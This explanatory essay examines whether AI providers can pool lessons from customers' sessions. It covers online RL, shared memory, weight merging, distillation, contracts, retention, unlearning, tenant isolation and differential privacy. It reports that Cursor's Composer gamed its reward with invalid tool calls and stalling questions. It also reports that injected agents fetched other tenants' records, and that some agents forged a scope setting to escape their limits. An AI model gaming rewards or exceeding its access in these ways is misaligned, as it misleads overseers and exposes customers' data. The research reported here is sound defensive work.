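
A provider can train its next model on customers' sessions, as Cursor does, without waiting for AI that learns on the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, made roughly this point in reply to Patel. As thezvi quotes him, labs in the scenario add a fine-tuning run every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. A commenter on Patel's December essay imagines tens of thousands of copies gathering data for the whole group, which could then learn a new job faster than a person even if it needed a thousand times as much data. The commenter makes an exception for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand wars.

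This answers the technical question well, but data isolation remains an obstacle because the provider still has to train on the customers' work.

A large pile of session records is also not enough by itself. Suppose a model with weights θ writes text x with probability p(x), and the provider trains it to imitate whatever it writes. Averaged over everything the model might write, the push on its weights is

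Σₓ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σₓ ∇p(x) = ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training would move the weights. The pushes cancel exactly, because the probabilities always add up to 1. With few samples they won't cancel perfectly, but what remains is noise. The model learns from its sessions only if they contain something it didn't supply itself, such as a lawyer's correction, a program that failed its tests or a client who went elsewhere.

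Cursor's products show how a provider can get this kind of signal from customers. Its Tab model guesses a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion, and the programmer can accept it or ignore it. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain, Cursor wanted the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance was at least 25%. In a simplified version of their method, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

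0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. This lesson seems well suited to pooling. Programmers probably have similar ideas about when a suggestion is annoying, and each click tells the provider so little that one small firm would take a long time to teach the same thing.

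Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, does harder work. Jackson and colleagues write that the signal from users is noisy and that Cursor needs large batches of it to see any progress. Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been throwing out examples with invalid tool requests, so Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task. After Cursor fixed that, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward. A firm training its own AI could make the same mistake, but the resulting behavior would stay within that firm, while Cursor ships each new version to all its users.

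Not every user contributes to the pool. According to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor doesn't train on data from customers who turn on Privacy Mode, but it may use the code, prompts and edits of those who turn it off. Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and their administrators can stop members from turning it off, so most of the training data probably comes from individual programmers. A bank that keeps its code out of the pool can still use the model that other people's sessions improved, so it has little reason to contribute.

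### A shared memory bank

A provider can also pool written lessons without changing the model's weights. ShareMem, a system built by Hu and colleagues, stores lessons as procedures with blanks in them. An entry about booking travel might tell the agent to check the user's budget and preferred departure time before it searches. The values for those blanks come from the receiving user's own memory, which no other agent can read. When the agent starts a task, it gets at most five entries, chosen from local and shared lessons together.

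Sharing lessons across customers brought small but consistent gains over local memory alone. On the web-navigation test, it added 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the language model. On VitaBench 2.0, where agents arrange deliveries, shop visits and trips, it added about 1.8 points to the average success rate, while local lessons had added almost nothing for agents that already knew the user's preferences. On a coding test, sharing added 0.2 to 2.9 points.

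Agents did worse on average when they could also see other users' preferences. Hu and colleagues gave agents up to three preferences from other users alongside at least seven of the current user's own, labelled whose they were, and told the agents not to follow the other users' preferences. On both VitaBench and the coding test, every model scored lower on average than it did with ShareMem. Some agents followed the wrong person's preferences despite the instruction. Among failed tasks in which the agent had seen other people's preferences, the researchers confirmed this mix-up in about 3.4% on each test, and in 10.7% for one model on the coding test. So there is a reason besides privacy to keep preferences with the user, since one firm's naming convention, for example, can be wrong at another.

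A shared memory also fails if its lessons are bad, which may be the more serious problem. In the main web-navigation test, agents learned from people's correct demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with agents' own attempts, including unsuccessful ones, the advantage of sharing fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. A real fleet would mostly have its own attempts to learn from. Filtering them helps somewhat. In a separate test where agents built up their memories as they worked, the advantage of sharing was 0.7 points when the system accepted any attempt with at least half its steps right, and 3.1 points when it accepted only nearly perfect ones. Most of that difference arose because agents without a shared pool did worse under the strict filter, which left them with hardly anything to learn from.

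More lessons don't necessarily make a better memory, either. On the coding test, Hu and colleagues tried a pool that only ever grew, and it reached more than 460 entries, many of them near-duplicates. A pool that the system could edit scored higher on all three sets of tasks, with 40, 17 and 1 entries. (One entry really was enough to win on the last set, though the agents still had their own local lessons.)

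### Averaging weights

If the customers' AIs have learned by changing their weights, the provider can try to average the changes. The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a repeated cycle.

1. The provider sends the current shared weights to a random group of customers.
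2. Each customer's system trains them for a few steps on its own data.
3. The provider averages the results, giving more weight to customers with more data, and starts again from the new average.

Each customer keeps its raw data but sends out its updates to be pooled. Every copy restarts from the shared weights each cycle, so no copy has time to drift far from the others.

Model merging skips the cycle. Developers let several specialists finish training and then combine them once. If θₖ is specialist k, then τₖ = θₖ − θ₀ is everything that it changed from the base model. The merged model is

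θ_merged = θ₀ + c × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K)/K

where K is the number of specialists and c is a multiplier that the developers choose. This is one concrete form of the operation P.

The difficulty is interference. Suppose the law firm's AI has raised a certain weight by 3 and the hospital's AI has lowered it by 3. Their average is 0, and both lessons vanish from that weight. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measure this as the variance of the changes across specialists:

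interference = average of the squares − square of the average

In the example, that is 9 − 0 = 9. If both AIs had raised the weight by 3, it would be 9 − 9 = 0.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges from four families of models. Fifteen left the merged model about as good as the base model or better, and seven made it much worse. The merge they studied most closely combined a maths specialist and a coding specialist from the Qwen2.5 family. They tried a plain average and then their own repair method, PRISM, which averages the changes, discards the small ones and shrinks the rest.

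| Model | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 83.8% | 53.6% | 34.1% |
| Coding specialist | 82.4% | 41.4% | 59.8% |
| Plain average | 23.0% | 5.8% | 13.4% |
| PRISM | 82.4% | 30.2% | 51.2% |

Averaging the two specialists produced a model that mostly couldn't do the school maths both of them could do. PRISM repaired much of the damage and beat both specialists on a broader set of six tests. But it was far behind the maths specialist at competition maths and behind the coding specialist at programming. A firm that replaced its own well-trained AI with a merged one like this would get worse results on the work it cares about.

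A provider can at least predict some bad merges. Lee and colleagues calculate a score from the weights alone, before anyone builds the merged model. It flagged five of the seven bad merges and none of the harmless ones, then correctly predicted 12 of 14 new cases. In a further experiment, the score for a pair of specialists grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text they had trained on. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern in merged models' performance. Plain averaging worked best when the specialists had done only a quarter to three quarters of the training that would have been best for each of them alone. When they had done five times that amount, the merged model lost 14 to 23 points on average. So merging may work worst when customers' AIs have learned the most, and a provider planning to merge them would want to do so early and often.

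Other results are more encouraging. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merged models that stay close to the base model often beat the best of the models they combine, while methods that move the weights far from the base cause forgetting. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adapts specialist models before merging so that they interfere with each other less. Its best merged models scored on average 2.9% higher than their own specialists in one model family and 4.6% higher in another. If these results hold at larger scale, interference depends largely on how the models are prepared before merging, and a provider could design its update rule from the start to produce updates that merge well.

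These experiments merged somewhere between two and about a dozen models, and a provider might have thousands of tenants. Averaging dilutes whatever only one of them has learned. With 1,000 tenants and c = 1, a change that only one firm's AI made survives at a thousandth of its original size. The provider could set c to 1,000 to restore it, but this would also amplify the noise. In the simple model that Lee and colleagues use, where each specialist's noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the merged model gets noise of

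c × σ/√K

which for c = K = 1,000 is about 32 times the noise in one customer's AI. Averaging is therefore good at keeping what many customers have learned in the same way. It's a poor way to build Patel's model that can do every job, because most of those skills would come from only a few customers.

### Distillation

Distillation avoids averaging the weights altogether. It is also what Millidge's hive mind would use. It works like self-distillation, except that every customer's AI is a teacher and the provider trains one shared student to match them all. In symbols, the student's weights θ should make

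Σᵢ (average over questions x in Qᵢ of KL(pᵢ(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)))

as small as possible. Here Qᵢ is a set of questions from customer i's line of work, pᵢ gives the probabilities that customer i's AI assigns to possible answers, p_θ gives the student's, and KL measures how far apart they are.

The teachers don't need to have the same design as the student, so the student can be next year's base model. A lesson that only one teacher has learned can also survive at full strength, as long as some question brings it out. But someone has to choose the questions. The best ones would come from the customers' own work, which they may not want to share, and a provider that invents questions will miss lessons it doesn't know exist.

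Disagreement between customers is a problem here too. If one law firm's AI always accepts a certain clause and another's always rejects it, a student that gives both teachers equal weight will accept it half the time. The student needs some way to tell which firm is asking, but a lesson that depends on the firm is really a preference, which ShareMem would have kept within the firm. As in the sleep experiments, even a student that matches its teachers may not make good use of what it has learned.

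### When is a customer better off learning alone?

A calculation shows who gains most from pooling. Suppose each customer's AI has to learn one number, such as how cautious that firm wants its contract reviews to be. The right number has variance 1 across customers. Each correction from staff gives an estimate of the firm's number with noise of variance 100. There are 1,000 customers, and each has made n corrections.

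An AI that learns alone averages its own firm's corrections. After n corrections, its expected squared error is 100/n, which starts high and keeps falling. Averaging every firm's corrections instead removes nearly all the noise, but the AI then gives every firm the same answer, so its error stays close to 1, the variance between firms, however much data comes in.

The AI can also start from the shared average and move towards its own firm's corrections as they accumulate. The best estimate is

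w × (own average) + (1 − w) × (shared average), with w = n/(n + 100)

and its error is about 100/(n + 100).

| Corrections per customer | Learning alone | Everyone's average | Shared start, local correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | about 1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1 | about 1 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.25 | about 1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1 | 0.01 |

With 25 corrections, an AI that learns alone has five times the error of one that starts from the shared average. With 400, the errors are 0.25 and 0.2, a difference a customer might not notice, and with 10,000 the difference disappears. Learning alone becomes more accurate than just using everyone's average at about 100 corrections. Pooling therefore helps new and small customers most, while big companies, which would have the most experience to contribute, would benefit least.

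Pooling across more customers helps little beyond the first hundred or so. For a firm with 25 corrections, a shared start based on 10 customers gives an error of about 1.1. The error falls to 0.83 with 100 customers and 0.80 with 1,000, then barely changes. Patel's guess about the millionth consultant looks right in this model, at least for lessons that are common to everyone.

Chen and colleagues prove something similar for a much wider class of problems. Suppose there are m customers with N observations in total, and R² measures how much the best model differs between customers. Ignoring constants, federated averaging has an error of at most 1/N + R², and learning alone has an error of at most m/N. No method can do fundamentally better than federated averaging when R² is below about m/N, or than learning alone when R² is above it. Since m/N is 1 divided by the number of observations per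 customer, this is the same crossover as in the example, apart from the noise level.

The theorem offers only two choices, even though the combined method wins in the table, because it ignores constant factors. The combined method never has less than half the error of the better simple method. The gap is largest at the crossover, where the combined method has an error of 0.5 and the others have 1. Customers would still value that improvement. The proof also assumes that the training problem has a single lowest point with smooth slopes around it, which isn't true of large neural networks, so the theorem is at best a guide to AI agents.

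One of the ShareMem experiments comes close to testing the same idea with real agents. Hu and colleagues kept the web-navigation tasks fixed and changed which users had which past experience. Sharing added 4.1 points when no user's agent had seen the website in its task, and 1.3 points when about half the tasks involved a website the user's agent had already seen. When nearly all of them did, the gain disappeared (−0.1 points). There were only 20 simulated users, but the pattern matches the calculation.

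The crossover also depends on how good the learning algorithm is. If a better update rule got ten times as much out of each correction, the noise variance would fall from 100 to 10, and customers would need only 10 corrections, instead of 100, to do better alone than with everyone's average. A breakthrough in continual learning could therefore make pooling less important for customers who stick to familiar work. For them, better learning can partly replace merging, although Patel's scenario treats the two as parts of the same explosion.

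### What the calculation leaves out

In the example, every customer learns a different version of the same thing, but real customers also learn different things. A dental practice that starts doing its own payroll has no payroll experience, and what its AI has learned from dental work won't help. The lessons of a thousand payroll departments could save it months. The case for pooling is strongest in situations like this, though a provider could provide much of the same knowledge by hiring payroll experts and training the AI on their work before release.

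Some skills may require data from several customers. Each law firm sees only its own side of a negotiation, and each insurer sees only the claims it receives. An AI that learned from all the insurers might notice that a garage was billing six of them for the same repair. An AI that learned from only one insurer's claims could not learn to catch that fraud, however long it had.

The calculation also ignores rare events. Suppose a dangerous software fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting any given customer in a year. An AI that learns alone will almost certainly not learn of the fault before it causes damage. Across 1,000 customers, the chance that at least one encounters it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the others could then learn from that case. Whether they do depends heavily on how the provider pools. A memory bank could carry the warning to everyone as a single note, while averaging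 a thousand sets of weights would almost erase it.

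## What do data-isolation promises forbid?

A warning about a software fault that comes from one company's work might help a thousand companies. Whether the provider can share it with others depends on that company's contract. Providers wrote these contracts for models that don't learn during use, when the main question was whether a provider could train its next model on what customers type. Applying them to an AI that keeps learning takes some interpretation.

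### What the providers promise

OpenAI's Services Agreement with businesses lets it use a customer's inputs and the model's outputs only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI can't use them to "develop or improve" its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, dates the current version to 1 January 2026 and had recorded no changes by 21 October.

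Anthropic's ban is narrower. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 2025, bar the company from training models on customers' inputs or outputs. That clause doesn't cover other kinds of improvement, but a separate confidentiality clause lets Anthropic use customers' material only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract.

Google Cloud promises not to train or fine-tune any AI model on a customer's data without the customer's permission or instruction, according to the clause that forum user msamo quotes in *Clarification on Training Restriction Clause in GCP Terms*. In a privacy paper, Google Cloud also counts what the model generates from customers' data as customer data.

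The companies also differ on who may use a model tuned on a customer's data. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* exempt fine-tuning from the training ban if it is solely for that customer's use. Google's 2024 terms went further. According to *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, a set of Japanese notes on those terms, only the customer may use the tuned model, and neither Google nor anyone else may access it, even after the contract ends.

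| | Training general models on customer data | Models tuned on one customer's data | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (January 2026) | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | The general limits on customer content apply | Opt-in sharing; feedback |
| **Anthropic** (June 2025) | Forbidden | Training must be solely for that customer's use | Opt-in partner programme; feedback |
| **Google Cloud** | Only with permission or instruction | Only the customer may use them (2024 wording) | Permission; feedback |

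Feedback is the exception to these promises that matters most for learning. OpenAI may use it without restriction or payment, and Google has the same right in an agreement for US government customers. If a lawyer types "you missed the indemnity" into the chat, the provider can't train on it because it is an input, but it can probably use the same words if she puts them in a feedback form. On OpenAI's testing page for developers, a thumbs-down can send the company the whole conversation, including uploaded files, if the account's owner has turned this on (OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*).

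Anthropic can change the promises in its standard terms with 30 days' notice, although the changes don't apply retroactively. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which would presumably take longer to change.

### Four cases

If the law firm's AI writes a note about the uncapped indemnity it missed and reads the note before the next review, none of the three companies' terms forbid this. The provider stores the note as part of a service the firm has asked for, and the model doesn't change.

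The AI could instead learn by changing weights that only this firm uses. Taken literally, Anthropic's training ban covers this because the firm's contracts are customer content, so Anthropic needs its exception for services that let a customer fine-tune a model. It is less clear whether the exception covers an AI that trains itself in the background on every correction, though a setting that the firm turns on would probably be enough. OpenAI and Google could also do this with the firm's agreement. Google already offers something similar in Vertex AI Agent Builder, a tool for building search and chat systems. According to Google Cloud's *Data governance and generative AI*, the tool automatically builds models for particular customers where applicable and uses each one only within that customer's project. So private weight updates are allowed, but a provider probably can't switch them on for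 everyone without asking.

The firm has less freedom to take the lessons elsewhere. Both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing AI models. A firm might break this rule if it trained an open model on several years of its AI's contract reviews so that it could leave its provider.

A provider needs permission from the firm and every other customer whose weight changes it averages together. By averaging them, OpenAI would be using customer content to improve its services. Anthropic's exception for training done solely for one customer would no longer apply. Under the 2024 wording, Google couldn't even open the tuned model. The weight changes seem to count as customer content because they come from training on it, though a provider might argue that they don't count because they are neither inputs nor outputs. Federated averaging, which leaves the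 raw documents with each customer, would still need permission, because the contracts restrict what the provider does with the data as well as where the data goes.

A firm can still choose to share. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), anyone who shares a customised version of ChatGPT gives OpenAI the right to copy, modify and distribute it, including its instructions. A law firm could publish its best contract-review instructions this way, but it would be giving them to its competitors.

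The terms are least clear about statistics. Suppose a provider wants to know whether a new update rule works. Token counts and crash reports contain nothing the firm wrote. In older terms for customers who used Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) allowed itself to use such data, which it defined to exclude customers' content, to understand how the service was performing. But it would be more useful to count how often the AI repeats a mistake that a lawyer has already corrected, and software has to read the lawyer's corrections to do that. The total would reveal almost nothing about the firm, but OpenAI would still have used the firm's content to improve its services, which its terms forbid on a literal reading. Anthropic would not be training a model, so only its confidentiality clause might forbid the count. Neither company's main clause makes an exception for aggregated or anonymised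 content. The simplest solution is for the firm to count the mistakes itself and submit the total as feedback.

The contracts therefore mostly support the claim that isolation blocks pooling and permits local learning. But a promise not to train is only one part of isolation, and the other parts can substantially restrict local learning.

### Learning under zero retention

Many regulated companies want zero data retention, under which the provider discards each prompt and response after analysing them. An AI can't learn from a day's work if the provider keeps nothing from it. What the AI has learned is also retained data, since a note about a client's indemnities is information about the client. If the provider has to discard either the experience Dᵢ or the learned state sᵢ, every session starts from θ₀.

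The law firm can get around this by keeping the notes on its own computers and sending them with each request, since the provider doesn't keep them between requests. This is harder with weights, because the provider of a closed model has to load the firm's adapter or private copy onto its own machines to run it.

A dispute in 2026 showed how seriously companies take data retention. In June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and responses from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for at least 30 days by default because, according to its *Covered Models*, some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. The company said it wouldn't train on the data, as Bloomberg's Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Many regulated companies accepted the reasoning but still couldn't use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise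 Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules about sensitive material. An AI that stored its lessons with the provider would presumably meet the same objections, so companies could need months of legal work before turning on learning, even if the lessons were never shared between customers.

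Anthropic's solution was to let each customer keep the 30-day log in its own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that counts as systemically important worldwide, and released an early version in November. Its software scans the log for signs of an attack and alerts the customer. Metz writes that Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the data behind it.

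Wilf-Townsend asked in 2025 whether AI companies or their customers would end up hosting individual sets of weights, and thought the answer would depend partly on regulation. Anthropic's experience suggests that large customers will push hard for their own storage. A provider could probably store notes, and perhaps adapters, in the same way as the logs. An update rule could also start from the month of work in the logs.

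### Deleting what an AI has learned

Companies sometimes have to delete data they were allowed to keep. Anthropic must destroy a customer's confidential information promptly on request, except for copies required by law or held in automatic backups. OpenAI must normally delete a customer's content within 30 days of the end of the contract. European law gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data. A client of the law firm could leave and ask for its files to be deleted while the firm's contract with the provider is still running.

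A firm can easily delete a note, though it also has to check any notes based on it. Removing what a model learned from a document is much harder once that learning is in the weights, because the firm can't simply subtract the document's effect.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and each training document moves the weight halfway towards a target. Ms Weber's document has a target of 8, so it moves the weight from 0 to 4. Mr Okoro's document has a target of 4, so the weight stays where it is. Ms Weber then asks the firm to erase her data. Subtracting the change her document made returns the weight to 0, but training on Mr Okoro's document alone would have moved it to 2. The subtraction also removes the effect his document would have had without hers, because each document's effect depends on the documents before it. In a real model, this happens across billions of weights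 and thousands of updates.

The firm can retrain from an earlier saved version without Ms Weber's data only if it has kept all the other data it has trained on since then. If it deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't retrain on anything older, so a strict retention policy makes erasure requests harder to honour. The firm can avoid this problem by training a separate adapter for each client and deleting it when the client leaves, but then each adapter has less data to learn from.

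### Barriers inside one company

Some companies have to keep information separate internally. A law firm that acts for two competitors may have to stop each client's team from seeing the other's files, and a bank has to keep its traders from learning about a secret takeover its advisers are working on. Help Net Security notes that many of the companies that objected to Anthropic's retention rule restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports. A bank could therefore need dozens of separate learned states within a single tenant.

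Separating client data within a firm can make its AIs much less accurate. In the earlier calculation, an AI that learned alone from 400 corrections had an expected error of 0.25. If the firm has to divide those corrections equally among 20 client teams, each team's AI learns from only 20, as it might at a small firm, and its expected error rises to 100/20 = 5. That is worse than the error of about 1 from using the average across all firms. The calculation assumes that every team wants the same thing from its AI, so the loss would be smaller where clients differ.

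Human lawyers manage this by carrying general skills from one client to the next while keeping confidences to themselves. An AI could do something similar with notes. Someone at the firm could approve "look for indemnities in the schedules" for everyone and restrict "this client will accept a cap of $5 million" to one team. Nobody can inspect an adapter this way, so a cautious firm would probably keep each one behind the barrier where it was trained, even if most of what it contained was harmless. Companies that keep fewer secrets between their own teams, such as manufacturers, should find local learning much easier.

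### Keeping an agent inside its tenant

Software has to enforce all these barriers, and AI agents make this harder. In most shared services, a program specifies which tenant's records to retrieve, and the service checks that the program's credential covers that tenant. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this check isn't enough for an AI agent, because the agent's requests depend on whatever it has read, which may include text written by an attacker.

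Their example is hotel software, where one manager may have access to many hotels. While the manager's agent is working on one hotel, an email with hidden instructions could persuade it to fetch the guest list of another. The check passes because the manager really is allowed to see both. In their notation, a successful attack on the agent of person p can reach

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over every tenant t in E(p)

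where E(p) is the set of tenants that p may see and Rows(t) is all of tenant t's records.

Baig and colleagues remove the tenant's name from the agent's requests. The agent asks for reservations between two dates, and the system works out which hotels the agent may search from a signed credential that the agent can't alter. A layer below the agent then filters every query. The filter must also cover linked records, because tenants in a real database aren't fully separate. In the worst case the researchers audited, 15.72% of rows linked to another hotel's records, for instance because a returning guest had first registered elsewhere.

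The researchers ran 373 trials with eight configurations of AI models. With the usual check, agents that had a plausible reason to look outside their scope tried to do so in 26 of 41 trials, and the service gave them the data all 26 times. After the researchers removed the tenant's name, no request to the tools could specify another tenant's data. But in 12 of 56 trials the agent got around the tools by forging a scope setting it could write to, so the barrier works only if the agent can't edit the record of what it may see.

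The live system also uses the weaker of the design's two versions, in which the application filters the queries, so any code that bypasses the filter can read every tenant's records. In the stronger version, the database itself blocks such reads, but the researchers have run this version only on a local test database.

Learning also makes isolation harder. The design opens a new database connection for each request, because a reused connection could carry one person's access over to the next person. This adds about 0.64 seconds per request on the researchers' own network, roughly 21 times as long as a typical query. But an agent that learns is meant to carry something over from one task to the next. If a manager's agent writes its lessons from ten hotels in one file, those lessons mix even though the agent was entitled to make every query. To prevent this, the system would have to use the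 credential to choose which notes the agent can read, as it does for records. If the agent stored its lessons in weights instead, the system would have to load a different adapter for each hotel.

### Will providers buy training rights, or demand them?

AI labs can do anything that isolation forbids if customers agree to it. Patel expects labs to seek that agreement by offering discounts or withholding their best models, once real use becomes the main way their models improve. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he compares the discounts labs might offer, especially for difficult and valuable work, to Google giving away search.

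The discounts already exist, and some are older than the prediction. In December 2024, OpenAI began offering free tokens to organisations that shared their inputs and outputs (*Good News! Extended*). They can get up to 1 million a day on its larger models and 10 million on its smaller ones. xAI has offered teams $150 a month in credit for sharing their requests (*Free Credits Program*). OpenAI also charges customers less to run a model they have tuned by reinforcement learning if they share the tuning data. This comes closest to what Patel describes, because the customer gets cheaper local learning in exchange for contributing to the pool.

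But these offers seem to be aimed at small developers, since $150 a month is unlikely to persuade a bank to share its data. OpenAI's Enterprise customers and customers with zero retention can't share their inputs and outputs this way. OpenAI also asks those who do share to leave out anything confidential, which would exclude most of a law firm's or a bank's work.

For a few months in 2026, companies that wouldn't let Anthropic keep their data couldn't use its best models. Anthropic wanted the data to detect misuse, not to train models, so this wasn't what Patel predicted. But it tested whether customers would give up some control of their data for a better model, and many refused. In August, OpenAI announced zero retention for its own advanced models, and less than a month later Anthropic revealed that it was working on storage that customers would control (Engadget's *Anthropic softens its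 data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). Anthropic has since offered some eligible customers temporary zero retention as well. OpenAI is testing a system that would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them, which would presumably prevent it from training on them.

So far, competition has pushed providers towards stronger isolation. That could change if customers' sessions became much more valuable for training. If one lab gave weekly model improvements only to customers who had agreed to training, a bank that refused would have to weigh protecting its secrets against using a worse model. Other labs would then be under pressure to ask for the same rights.

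## Can lessons cross between customers even when their data does not?

A bank that won't let its provider train on its sessions might still agree to share general lessons from them. Suppose its AI has learned that identity checks often fail because a passport and a company registry spell the same foreign name differently. That lesson would help other banks and reveals nothing about any particular customer. Companies could share such lessons on purpose, but lessons may also pass between companies by accident, sometimes in text that seems to contain none.

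### Sharing the lesson and keeping the records

*Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general plan for deliberate sharing. Each organisation keeps its raw records and the full logs of its agents' work to itself. Each round of sharing goes roughly as follows.

1. Each organisation turns its agents' experience into something more general, such as a written insight, a procedure, a rule for judging the agents' work or a set of changed weights.
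2. Its software drops any written lesson that too few of its records support. It then strips identifying details from the rest or adds noise to them.
3. A coordinator merges what everyone sends. It can average weights, but it needs a language model to merge text.
4. Each organisation fits the result to its own agents and can reject what doesn't help.

One of their examples is the spelling of foreign names. In another, a bank's agent learns that three wrong one-time codes lock an account for 30 minutes, so it should pass the applicant to a person instead of trying again.

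The plan has three aims, which Yang and colleagues combine in one quantity to maximise:

(average usefulness) − λₚ × (average leakage) − λ_c × (communication)

Here λₚ and λ_c are the weights the organisations give to privacy and to the cost of sending data. Privacy and usefulness conflict because the details that make a lesson useful often identify where it came from. More general advice is usually safer but teaches less. Even a general rule can give away a trade secret, such as how a bank decides whom to check.

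Communication looks like the easiest of the three. In the systems that Yang and colleagues review, sending adapters takes about 76 megabytes per round, while sending skills takes 0.1 to 0.3 megabytes for a whole run. But a small file isn't necessarily private. Anyone who receives a note can read it, while an attacker who receives changed weights first has to reconstruct the text behind them. None of the five systems that share text or rules has a formal privacy guarantee, though the developers of two tested whether an attacker could reconstruct private material.

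Yang and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They offer a framework, a survey of existing methods and two short proofs, one of which shows how an organisation can avoid lessons that make its agents worse. The organisation tests each lesson on n of its own tasks and accepts it only if the score rises by at least 2e, where

e = √( ((m + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / 2n )

m is the number of lessons on offer, and η is the risk of ending up worse off that the organisation will tolerate. With ten lessons, a 5% risk and 1,000 test tasks, 2e comes to about 15 percentage points. In the ShareMem experiments, sharing usually added less than 5 points, so this rule would have rejected nearly everything. Detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 24,000 test tasks, which few companies have. In practice, most would have to accept lessons on weaker evidence.

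### Differential privacy

Removing names doesn't guarantee privacy, because a reader may recognise a client from the other details. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one customer. Suppose 1,000 customers report whether their AI has met a certain software fault, and the provider adds a small random number to the total, typically shifting it by about 1. If 300 customers have met the fault, the provider might publish 299 or 302, which is just as useful. If only one has, nobody can tell from the published number whether the true count was one or zero, which protects that customer but also hides a warning the others needed.

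Formally, if D and D′ are two sets of data that differ in one record, then for any possible set of results

P(result from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′) + δ

A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. When training a model, developers usually get this guarantee by limiting how much each example can contribute to a weight update and adding noise to the combined update.

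The noise makes models less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI and 231 on science that didn't exist when GPT-J's original training data ended. They then asked GPT-J to write articles on those subjects and used another model to check each claim.

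| Training | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None on these articles | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary training raised the model's score on the AI articles by about 5 points. With private training at ε = 16, the model kept only 1 of those points, and at ε = 8 it did no better than a model that had never seen the articles. On science, where it probably knew more to begin with, it kept about a third of the gain. The private models made up what they had failed to learn instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to appear several times before a private model learned it.

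Differential privacy therefore works best for lessons that many customers have in common. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, already uses it in production. The method presumably suits next-word prediction because many people type the same phrases. Researchers have also trained a whole language model this way. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that they detected no memorised training text in the model, but that it performed worse than models without this protection.

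### Private facts in what an AI has learned

Lin and colleagues surveyed 180 works to see what happens to private facts when a personal agent learns. In their example, a scheduling assistant may store its user's medical restriction in memory, and that fact may then shape a summary, a revised prompt and a reusable skill. If the user deletes the original note, everything derived from it remains, and the software can't find it all unless it has recorded where each piece came from. Keeping conversations on the user's own device doesn't solve the problem if summaries of them go into a shared store of skills.

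Repetition also weakens differential privacy. If a fact appears in k records, the standard guarantee for that fact weakens from ε to kε. At ε = 1, a fact in ten records could make a result up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. A developer can design the guarantee to cover all the records containing a fact instead of a single record, but this usually requires more noise. The facts a company most wants to protect, such as a major client's plans, may appear in hundreds of its documents.

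Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repetition in training data affects the leakage of personal details. They put email addresses and phone numbers into the data between 1 and 50 times, trained four small models on it, and tried to recover the details with no access beyond questioning the models. After ordinary training, two of the models leaked at least half of the details that had appeared ten times. A third model reached that level only at 50 repetitions, and VaultGemma never did. With differential privacy at ε = 5, none of the models leaked any of the details, though this made some of them noticeably worse at other tasks. Larger models might behave differently.

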